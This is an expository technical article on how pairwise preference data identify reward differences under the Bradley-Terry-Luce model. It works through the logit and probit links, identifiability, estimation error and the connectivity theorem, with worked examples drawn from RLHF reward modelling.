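# Identifying reward differences from pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

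## Pairwise choices and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model gives the probability that a judge prefers one option to another. Each option has a numerical score, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Statisticians use the model to rate chess players, wines and academic journals from pairwise comparisons. Developers of large language models use it to turn judgements that one answer is better than another into numerical scores for answers.

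An *alternative* (or *action*, in reinforcement learning) is one of the things that judges compare, such as a response to a prompt. Its *reward* is the number that the model assigns to it. Nobody observes rewards, so the analyst has to infer them from the judges' choices. Under the BTL model, the analyst can infer the differences between rewards from these choices, but not their overall level.

### Why developers collect comparisons

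In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using only human judgement, collected as choices rather than numerical scores. Contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers found that people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores "in some domains", and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. A contractor needed three to five seconds for an average query, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

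For language models, the alternative to collecting comparisons is often to have people write ideal answers. Tone, politeness and harmlessness seldom come down to one correct response that a system could imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the chosen answer need not be good. Both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the judge's preference for the less wrong one. A comparison therefore gives information only about relative quality, which is why it leaves the level of the reward undetermined.

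### The model in two forms

Judges disagree about which answer is better, so a rule that the better answer always wins would not fit the data. The labelers who ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The BTL model therefore gives each pair of answers a *choice probability*, the probability that a judge prefers one to the other.

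The older form of the model gives each alternative $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

The form that machine learning uses replaces the strength by its logarithm, the reward $r_i = \log \gamma_i$, which may be any real number. Substituting $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

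$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

So the two forms are equivalent, and the second shows that only the difference $r_i - r_j$ matters. The logistic function $\sigma$ is the model's *link function*, the increasing function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. Other link functions define other models. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution. The odds that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ are $\gamma_i/\gamma_j = e^{r_i - r_j}$, so reward differences are in log-odds units.

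Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their strengths are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The table gives the probability that a judge prefers the row answer to the column answer.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| **B** | 0.731 | – | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| **C** | 0.881 | 0.731 | – | 0.269 |
| **D** | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.731 | – |

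A reward gap of 1 always gives a win probability of 0.731, so B beats A as often as D beats C. A gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 3 gives 0.953, so each further step adds less to the probability than the last. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

The model also restricts the choice probabilities strongly. Four answers form six pairs, and each pair could have its own probability, but under the model three reward gaps determine all six. For $n$ alternatives, the model reduces $n(n-1)/2$ free probabilities to $n-1$ free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). This lets us learn about many pairs from a few comparisons, but the true probabilities may not fit the model.

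### Origins and Luce's choice axiom

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model to rate chess players from tournament results and published it in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). He called the strengths *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it was named after them. The name also includes the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who gave the model an axiomatic basis in 1959.

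Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. Write $p_T(i)$ for the probability that a person picks $i$ from the full set $T$, and $p_S(i)$ for the probability that the person picks $i$ when only the subset $S$ is on offer. The axiom requires, for every subset $S$ and every $i$ in it,

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

In other words, adding or removing other alternatives does not change the relative odds of two alternatives. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retells Luce's argument for this axiom, in which a person chooses in two stages, first narrowing the full set $T$ to $S$ and then picking from $S$. Luce held that for a simple decision the route should make no difference, so the probability of narrowing to $S$ times the probability of then picking $i$ should be the same for every $S$ containing $i$.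 When $S = T$, this product is $p_T(i)$, and the axiom follows.

The model follows from the axiom. Let the strength of $i$ be $p_T(i)$ times any positive constant, and let $S$ be the pair $\{i, j\}$. The axiom then gives the strength formula. In the example, a person who sees all four answers at once picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. If A and B are removed, D is chosen over C with probability 0.644/(0.644 + 0.237) = 0.731, as in the table. The freedom to choose the constant is the same freedom that leaves the level of the rewards undetermined.

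I. J. Good had derived the model in 1955 using only pairs. His approach suits preference data better, since a judge comparing two answers never sees the full set. Good required that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of C over B times the odds of B over A equal the odds of C over A. In the example, the odds of B over A and of C over B are each 2.72 to 1, and their product, 7.39 to 1, is the odds of C over A. Hamilton and colleagues show that this requirement and the assumption that one strength number describes each alternative together imply the BTL formula.

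### Training a reward model on the choices

A *reward model* for language models is itself a language model with its final layer replaced by a small one that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. For one recorded choice, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss to minimize is

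$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model puts B one unit above A. A judge who picks B then adds 0.313 to the loss, and a judge who picks A adds 1.313. If 73.1% of a large number of judges pick B, the average loss is smallest when the fitted gap is exactly 1. Widening the gap would raise the loss from judges who pick A by more than it lowers the loss from those who pick B, and narrowing it would do the reverse. This is ordinary logistic regression with reward differences in place of the usual predictors. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on the fitted reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

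For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The developers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They attributed this to the strong correlation among comparisons from the same labeling task, and afterwards kept all pairs from a prompt together as one training item. Six comparisons from one ranking provide less information than six separate judgements, so calculations that treat comparisons as independent call for caution.

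The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, uses the same objective on human preference pairs, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model and making one pass through the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, attributes the continued use of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to the simple loss it provides, and notes that the model should not be assumed to capture every source of variation in preferences.

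### Identification and estimation

Add the same constant $c$ to every reward, and nothing happens to the choice probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{r_i + c}}{e^{r_i + c} + e^{r_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{r_i}}{e^c\,(e^{r_i} + e^{r_j})} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}.$$

Rewards of 10, 11, 12 and 13 produce the same table as 0, 1, 2 and 3. A million judges could not tell the two lists apart. (Rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 are another matter: they would raise the 0.731 for neighbouring answers to 0.881, so the choices do fix the unit.)

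A quantity is *identified* if the exact choice probabilities, which we could learn from unlimited data, determine it uniquely. The differences between the four rewards are identified, but the reward of A alone is not, so giving it a value requires fixing the additive constant by convention.

*Estimation* means inferring a quantity from a finite sample. If the true gap is 1 and 68 of 100 judges prefer B to A, the fitted gap is 0.75. More judges would reduce this kind of error but would not help determine the level of the rewards, so it is worth settling identification before spending money on data.

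Reward differences can also be identifiable when the sample gives no finite estimate of them. Suppose one judge compares A with B, another compares B with C, and a third compares C with D, and the better answer wins each time. Exact choice probabilities for these three pairs would determine every reward difference. But the three choices alone give no finite estimate, because each choice becomes more probable as the fitted gap between its two rewards widens, so maximum likelihood pushes all three gaps towards infinity. The method in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) has this problem because it queries each selected pair of responses once. It penalizes the squared size of the rewards, which keeps the estimates finite but makes their size depend partly on the penalty weight the analyst chooses. Without a penalty, the estimates can be finite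 only if, for every way of splitting the alternatives into two groups, each group contains an alternative that some judge has preferred at least once to an alternative in the other group. Hamilton and colleagues credit this condition to the mathematician L. R. Ford.

### Strata and comparison graphs

Judges almost never compare every alternative with every other. A *stratum* is a set of alternatives that judges compare with each other but not with anything outside the set. In language modelling, a stratum is usually the set of responses to one prompt, since people choose between two answers to the same question. In a control problem, it may be the set of actions available in one state. For example, judges may compare a robot's possible actions at one junction, and separately its possible actions at the next. Groups of annotators can also form strata. If doctors and patients judge the same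 four answers and the analyst gives each group its own rewards, the answers form one stratum for doctors and another for patients, because nobody chooses between an answer as doctors see it and an answer as patients see it.

Each stratum has its own free constant. For prompts, *From Approximation to Emergence* states as a proposition that adding a prompt-dependent shift to the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. The strata depend on how people collected the data, not on the subject matter. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors generally began from different states, so the contractors compared clips across states. When users compare whole language models on thousands of different prompts, comparisons from all those prompts contribute to a single set of rewards.

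Within a stratum, the comparisons can be represented as a *comparison graph*. Its nodes are the alternatives, and an edge joins two nodes if judges compare that pair. A *connected component* is a maximal set of nodes in which a path of edges links any two nodes. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the graph has two components. If they compare all six pairs, as in an InstructGPT ranking of four responses, the graph has one component and more edges than it needs to be connected.

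A *spanning tree* is a connected comparison graph without cycles. For $n$ alternatives it has $n-1$ edges, so the four answers need three, and removing any edge would disconnect the graph. Using a spanning tree instead of all pairs avoids many more comparisons as $n$ grows. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, of which a spanning tree uses 99. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* uses random spanning trees for this reason.

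A spanning tree on four answers is either a star or a path. In a *star*, judges compare one central answer with each of the others; with A at the centre, the edges are A–B, A–C and A–D. In a *path*, they compare each answer with the next in a line, for instance A–B, B–C and C–D. The reward gaps in this star are 1, 2 and 3, which give choice probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. In this path, every gap is 1 and every probability is 0.731.

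## Recovering a reward difference from a choice probability

In the star centred on A, judges prefer B, C and D to A with probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. To get the reward gaps back, the analyst solves the BTL formula for the gap. Write $p$ for the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$, and $d = r_i - r_j$ for the reward difference. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} \;\Longrightarrow\; \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{-d} \;\Longrightarrow\; d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

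The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the judge picks $i$, so the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds (the *log-odds* or *logit*). The odds of B, C and D over A are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09 to 1, and their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3. Recovering a reward difference this way is called *link inversion*, and it works on one pair at a time. On the path from A through B and C to D, it gives a difference of 1 for each adjacent pair, and these add up to the difference of 3 between A and D.

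Other link functions allow the same step. If $p = F(d)$ for some link $F$, then $d = F^{-1}(p)$.

### Conditions for the inversion

Inverting the link recovers the reward difference only if the analyst knows the link, the link is strictly increasing, $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and all the choices summarized by $p$ come from one reward scale.

If the link function had a flat stretch, many different reward gaps would give the same choice probability. The extreme case is a judge who always picks the better answer, however small the margin. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, where judges always prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, as do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Suppose an agent must choose between the second outcome for certain and a coin toss between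 the first and the third. The coin toss has an expected reward of −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so the agent cannot tell which action is better, even with unlimited comparisons. In *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), a mathematical treatment of random choice, utility differences likewise become irrelevant when every ranking is deterministic.

Under the BTL model, a finite reward gap never makes a choice probability exactly 0 or 1, but a large gap brings it very close to one of them. Theorists often rule out such extreme probabilities by assumption. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, require every choice probability to lie between some $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the logistic link, the rewards of any two alternatives that judges compare can then differ by at most 4.6.

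If annotators differ in their rewards or reliability, pooling their choices violates the condition of a single reward scale, because the log-odds of the average choice probability need not equal the average reward difference.

### Temperature and the unit of reward

One way to derive the BTL model is to assume that annotators judge rewards with noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out a version in which each answer has a fixed true reward, and an annotator sees that reward plus a personal bias. The annotator picks whichever answer looks better. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the choice probability is the logistic function of the reward difference. The link function therefore describes the noise in annotators' judgements.

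Noise can be larger or smaller, and a *temperature* $\beta > 0$ expresses this:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}\right), \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}.$$

With a temperature $\beta$, inverting the link gives only the ratio of the reward difference to $\beta$. Rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 with $\beta = 2$ produce exactly the same choice probabilities as 0, 1, 2 and 3 with $\beta = 1$, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two cases. Choices determine the unit of reward in the standard BTL model only because that model sets $\beta$ to 1. As Sun and colleagues note, the scale of the noise can be absorbed into the rewards.

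So one unit of reward is the gap that multiplies the odds by $e$ (about 2.72). A gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles the odds. This unit depends on the judges as well as the answers. If judges with half the noise compared the same four answers, B would beat A 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the fitted gap would be 2 instead of 1.

For many purposes the unknown temperature does not matter, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which behaviour has the highest average reward. The temperature does matter when the reward is weighed against something else. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point, and the scale of the reward then determines how much drift is acceptable for a better answer.

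### The probit link

If the difference between the annotator's two biases is normally distributed instead, the link is the normal distribution function $\Phi$, which gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The inverse link, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the *probit*. The table shows both inversions for the same choice probabilities.

| Choice | Probability | Gap by logit | Gap by probit | Logit divided by probit |
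|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| C over A | 0.881 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
| D over A | 0.953 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.80 |

Much of the discrepancy comes from the units. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) compares the links through the signed score $2p - 1$, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For nearly equal alternatives, this score rises by $1/(2\beta)$ per unit of gap under the logistic link and by $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\beta$, or about $0.80/\beta$, under the probit link. With $\beta = 1$ in both, one probit unit therefore corresponds to about 1.6 logit units. But the last column of the table rises from 1.62 to 1.80, so no single change of unit makes the two sets of gaps agree. The ratio rises because the logistic distribution has heavier tails and needs a relatively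 larger gap to reach a probability of 0.953.

The analyst cannot tell from the star alone which link is right, because either link can fit the three probabilities exactly with three gaps. The links give different probabilities for pairs that judges have not compared, such as C and D. D beats C with probability 0.731 under the logistic link, and with probability 0.688 under the probit link, where the gap is 1.67 − 1.18 = 0.49. Even if we knew the star's three probabilities exactly, we would need about 430 comparisons of C with D for this difference to reach two standard errors.

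This is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' remark that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Makur and Singh tested both links on human comparisons of language models from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, starting with the language models that had the most data. For small groups of language models, only about 10% of their test statistics exceeded the threshold for rejecting the link. With 21 language models, about 60% did, and the probit model also deviated more as language models were added. Switching links therefore seems unlikely to fix a bad fit in data of this kind.

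### What remains when nobody knows the link

If we know only that the link is strictly increasing and that equal rewards give a probability of one half, we can still rank the two alternatives, since $p > 1/2$ means that $i$ has the higher reward. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) uses a weaker assumption, a condition on one quantile of the noise, under which a single threshold on the choice probability separates the two possible rankings. The threshold is one half if the noise difference has a median of zero.

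When the same link applies to every pair, we can also rank the gaps, because a higher choice probability means a larger gap. The running example is a special case because B beats A exactly as often as C beats B and D beats C. The three gaps are therefore equal under any strictly increasing link, and only the unit and level of the rewards remain undetermined. If the rewards were 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.5 instead, all six gaps would differ and we could learn only their order from the choices. Rewards of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 put the gaps in the same order, so they would fit the same probabilities under a different link. With a continuum of alternatives, we could determine the spacing by repeatedly finding midpoints, but four answers to a prompt are too few for this.

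Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify the good response. They therefore treat the BTL model as one choice among several and propose training an ordinary classifier instead. Their argument holds when a system generates several answers and keeps the best. It is less convincing when a system has to average over uncertain outcomes, as a reinforcement learner does.

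Wang, Liu and Jin give a counterexample for that second use. Judges prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. The logistic link fits these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and a piecewise-linear link fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. An agent then chooses between outcome 2 for certain and a lottery that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise. The lottery is worth about −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, so outcome 2 is better under the first and the lottery is better under the second. (The published proof swaps 0.61 and 0.39, apparently by mistake, since outcome 2 would then be better under both links.) Both values are close to zero, and the example shows that an unknown link can change the best action, but not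 that it often does.

### Sensitivity to errors in the probability

So far $p$ has been exact. In practice it comes from a finite number of choices, and the inversion magnifies its errors. The derivative of the inverse link is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The derivative of the reward difference with respect to $p$, $1/(p(1-p))$, is 4 at $p = 0.5$, about 21 at 0.95 and about 101 at 0.99. If the estimated probability is off by one percentage point, the estimated reward gap changes by 0.04 when the answers are equally good, and by about 0.22 for D against A. At 0.99 the linear approximation fails, because the true gap is 4.60 but an estimate of 0.98 gives 3.89 and an estimate of 1.00 gives infinity.

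Suppose $m$ judges compare $i$ and $j$ independently and $k$ of them prefer $i$. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is $\log\big(k/(m-k)\big)$, the log-odds of the observed share. That share has variance $p(1-p)/m$. Multiplying by the square of the derivative gives the approximate variance of the estimated gap:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}.$$

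The analyst does not know $p$ but can substitute the observed share, which turns the formula into $1/k + 1/(m-k)$. The earlier estimate of 0.75 came from 68 votes out of 100 for B over A, so its standard error is $\sqrt{1/68 + 1/32} = 0.21$. The true gap of 1 is a little over one standard error above the estimate.

Larger reward differences take more comparisons to estimate to the same precision. The next table gives the standard error from 100 comparisons and the number of comparisons needed to reduce it to 0.1.

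| Pair | True gap | Standard error with 100 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.23 | 509 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.31 | 952 |
| A and D | 3 | 0.47 | 2,214 |

Two equally good answers would need 400 comparisons. Relative to the gap, however, the standard error is largest for A and B, at 23%, compared with 15% for A and C and 16% for A and D. Close pairs give the smallest absolute error, but they are poor for estimating the ratio of one gap to another.

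### Unanimous answers

The variance formula is reliable only if both answers win a fair number of times. If 20 judges compare D with A, on average fewer than one will prefer A. The probability that all 20 prefer D is $0.953^{20}$, or about 38%, and the estimated gap is then infinite. With 50 judges this probability is about 9%, and with 100 it is a little under 1%. If 20 judges compare B with A, the probability that all of them prefer B is only 0.2%.

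Discarding unanimous pairs would be a mistake because it removes the samples that suggest a large reward difference. There are several better remedies, but each introduces some bias.

The simplest is to add half a count to each side:

$$\hat d = \log\frac{k + \tfrac12}{m - k + \tfrac12}.$$

Twenty votes out of 20 then give $\log 41$, or 3.71. For a single pair, this adjustment is the same as a general bias correction that the statistician David Firth published in 1993. Such corrections remove the leading term of the bias in large samples. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, caution that the remaining terms form an infinite series, so removing the first does not guarantee that the bias is small.

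Another remedy is to bound the rewards so that no estimated gap can exceed a limit set in advance. An infinite estimate is then replaced by the limit. Wang, Shah and Ravi show that setting the limit at the largest possible gap biases the estimates toward zero, because when the true gap is at the limit, the estimate can fall below it but can't exceed it. Without a limit, the estimates are biased away from zero. The log-odds curve gets steeper as $p$ rises above one half, so an overestimate of $p$ changes the gap more than an equally large underestimate. Wang, Shah and Ravi therefore "stretch" the limit somewhat beyond the largest possible gap, so that the two biases partly cancel.

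Wang, Shah and Ravi analyse $n$ alternatives with $k$ comparisons of every pair, where the rewards sum to zero and lie within $B$ of zero. If the estimates are limited to exactly this range, the worst bias of any reward is at least of order $1/\sqrt{nk}$. With any fixed limit above $B$, it is at most of order $(\log n + \log k)/(nk)$, which shrinks much faster. The mean squared error is of order $1/k$ in both cases, so the looser limit reduces the bias without worsening that rate. They simulated 25 alternatives with rewards evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair. A limit of 1 made the best alternatives look worse than they were and the worst ones look better, and a limit of 2 reduced this distortion considerably. They recommend guessing $B$ generously, since analysts seldom know it.

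The third remedy is a penalty on large gaps. The analyst subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} d^2$ from the log-likelihood and maximizes the result. The penalty always pulls the estimate towards zero. After 20 unanimous votes, a weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives an estimated gap of 2.13, and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 3.91.

The table shows these remedies applied to 20 comparisons of D with A. The last column is the average estimate over all possible samples, which would be 3 for an unbiased method.

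| Method | 20 of 20 prefer D | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | infinite | 2.94 | 2.20 | undefined |
| Half a count | 3.71 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Limit at 3 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 2.75 |
| Limit at 4 | 4.00 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 3.13 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | 2.13 | 1.81 | 1.54 | 1.84 |

A limit of 4 does best here only because it suits a true gap of 3. Adding half a count does nearly as well without a guess about the size of the gap, so it is a sensible default for a single pair. The penalty of weight 1 does badly because it amounts to a prior belief that most gaps are smaller than 1. The shrinkage is reasonable if the analyst has good reason to believe that.

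### Supplying rewards to a reinforcement learner

Wang, Liu and Jin use link inversion to answer the theoretical question of whether learning from preferences is harder than learning from rewards. A standard reinforcement learner tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward for it. A learner that relies on human feedback receives only choices between pairs of *trajectories*, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The researchers put an interface called Preference-to-Reward (P2R) between the people and the learner to convert choices into numbers, so that the learner can run unchanged.

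Let each trajectory have $H$ steps and a true total reward $r^*(\tau)$ between 0 and $H$. A *comparison oracle*, which stands for the human evaluators, prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau'))$. P2R then works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a fixed point of comparison.
2. Start with a set of candidate reward functions that is known to include the true one.
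3. When the learner requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, return the stored value if there is one.
4. Otherwise, check how far the remaining candidates disagree about $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If they agree to within a tolerance $2\epsilon_0$, return the value from any of them without asking anybody.
5. If they disagree by more, query the oracle $m$ times on $\tau$ against $\tau_0$ and let $\bar o$ be the share of answers that favour $\tau$. Return the number $\hat r$ between $-H$ and $H$ for which $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to $\bar o$.
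6. Drop the candidates whose total squared disagreement with the values obtained so far from the oracle is too large.

Step 5 inverts the link, and because rewards are bounded, unanimous comparisons give $H$ or $-H$ instead of infinity. Every query involves $\tau_0$, so the comparison graph is a star. If the four answers of the running example were trajectories and A were $\tau_0$, the learner would receive approximately 1, 2 and 3 for B, C and D. These values are all too low by the same unknown amount, $r^*(\tau_0)$, which does not affect which policy is best.

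The guarantee requires the true reward function to belong to the candidate class. The link must also be known, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ and a slope of at least $\alpha > 0$ everywhere between $-H$ and $H$. The learner must also be robust, meaning it still finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when every reward is off by up to some amount $g(\epsilon)$.

The slope condition controls the error of the inversion. With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, the observed share $\bar o$ lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/m}$ of the true probability. The fitted probability $\sigma(\hat r)$ is at least as close to $\bar o$ as the true one is, so it lies within twice that distance of the true one. A slope of at least $\alpha$ means that an error in probability grows by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$ when converted into reward. Hence

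$$\big|\hat r - (r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0))\big| \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}}.$$

This bound is safe but very loose. For the logistic link with $H = 3$, so that $\alpha = 0.045$, it requires about 29,000 comparisons to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95% confidence. The variance formula suggests about 340, even for a true gap of 3. The bound grows with $1/\alpha^2$ because it allows for the sampling noise of an even contest, but the observed share is less noisy when the contest is lopsided.

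The main theorem says that the learner needs no more attempts at the task than it would with true rewards. The number of queries to the oracle is at most of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}^2}{\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the *eluder dimension* of the candidate reward functions (with a free constant added to each), roughly the number of mistakes one may have to make before identifying the right function. One factor $d_{\mathcal R}$ limits how many trajectories require queries, and the other comes from the number of queries for each. For a task with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where the oracle compares individual state-action pairs, Wang, Liu and Jin obtain a query bound of order $H^2|S|^2|A|^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, again apart from logarithms.

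The number of queries thus depends on how complicated the reward is, and does not grow in proportion to the learner's attempts at the task. Asking people about every trajectory would also work, but their workload would grow with the amount of training, and the learner would have to wait for their answers each time. Fitting a complete reward model beforehand, as the InstructGPT developers did, requires data that already cover the relevant behaviour.

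The bound's weak point is its dependence on $\alpha$, the minimum slope of the logistic link. The slope at $H$ is roughly $e^{-H}$, so the factor $1/\alpha^2$ grows like $e^{2H}$ and is about 485 million at $H = 10$. Wang, Liu and Jin acknowledge this exponential growth and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum. That seems plausible, given how much the bound overstates the number of queries needed even at $H = 3$. They also describe a second algorithm that fits the rewards to all recorded choices by likelihood instead of inverting the link pair by pair. In the setting they compare, this reduces the dependence of the query bound on $d_{\mathcal R}$ from cubic to linear.

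Both the reduction and the variance formula assume that repeated answers to the same question are independent. Answers from 20 different annotators may be close to independent, but one annotator who sees the same pair 20 times will probably remember the first answer. Wang, Liu and Jin consider collecting the repetitions faster by having an evaluator rank many copies of the two trajectories at once, but doubt that anyone would judge the copies independently.

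## Which comparisons are enough

Link inversion turns each compared pair into one reward difference. Suppose judges compare only A with B and C with D, and the analyst learns that B is one unit above A and D is one unit above C. The analyst still can't tell whether C and D are better than A and B. Also comparing B with C would determine all four rewards up to a shared additive constant. In general, the comparisons are enough to identify every reward difference exactly when the comparison graph is connected.

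### The connectivity theorem

Suppose the BTL model holds in a stratum and the analyst knows the exact choice probability of every compared pair. These probabilities determine all rewards in the stratum up to one common constant if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

To prove that connectivity is sufficient, take any two alternatives $i$ and $j$. A connected graph contains a path $i = k_0, k_1, \ldots, k_m = j$ in which judges compare each alternative with the next. Write $p_t$ for the probability that a judge prefers $k_t$ to $k_{t-1}$. The intermediate rewards cancel, so

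$$r_j - r_i = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\big(r_{k_t} - r_{k_{t-1}}\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The analyst knows every term on the right and therefore knows the difference between any two rewards. Only the common level remains free.

Suppose judges compare A with C, A with D, and B with D. The path from B to C runs through D and then A, and the log-odds of preferring the next item at each step are 2, −3 and 2. These add up to 1, so C's reward is one unit above B's. The analyst can therefore predict that 73.1% of judges would prefer C to B, even though no judge compared the two.

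Connectivity is necessary because, if the graph is disconnected, we can add a constant $t$ to every reward in just one component without changing the compared pairs' choice probabilities. Each compared pair lies either wholly inside the component or wholly outside it, so its reward difference stays the same. But the difference between an alternative inside and one outside changes by $t$. Since $t$ can be any number, the compared pairs' choice probabilities don't restrict that difference.

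If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the analyst can add the same number to the rewards of C and D without changing the fit to the data. The table shows three lists of rewards that fit equally well.

| Shift of C and D | Rewards of A, B, C, D | B over A | D over C | C over A | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | D |
| −2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 | B and D tie |
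| −5 | 0, 1, −3, −2 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.047 | B |

Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (the maximum likelihood estimator), note that no amount of data is enough to rank two items from different components. Comparing any one of the four pairs with one item in each component would connect the graph.

The proof uses the logistic function only to turn probabilities into reward differences, so the theorem holds for any known, strictly increasing link. The theorem assumes that each reward can vary independently of the others. If the analyst assumes instead that rewards depend on a few features of the answers, a disconnected graph is sometimes enough.

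### The matrix form

We can write the same argument as a system of linear equations. The *incidence matrix* $M$ has one row for each compared pair and one column for each alternative. The row for a pair contains 1 in the column of one alternative, −1 in the column of the other, and 0 elsewhere. If $\ell$ is the list of log-odds and $r$ the list of rewards, then $\ell = Mr$. For the path from A through B and C to D, this is

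$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0&0\\0&-1&1&0\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r_A\\r_B\\r_C\\r_D\end{pmatrix}.$$

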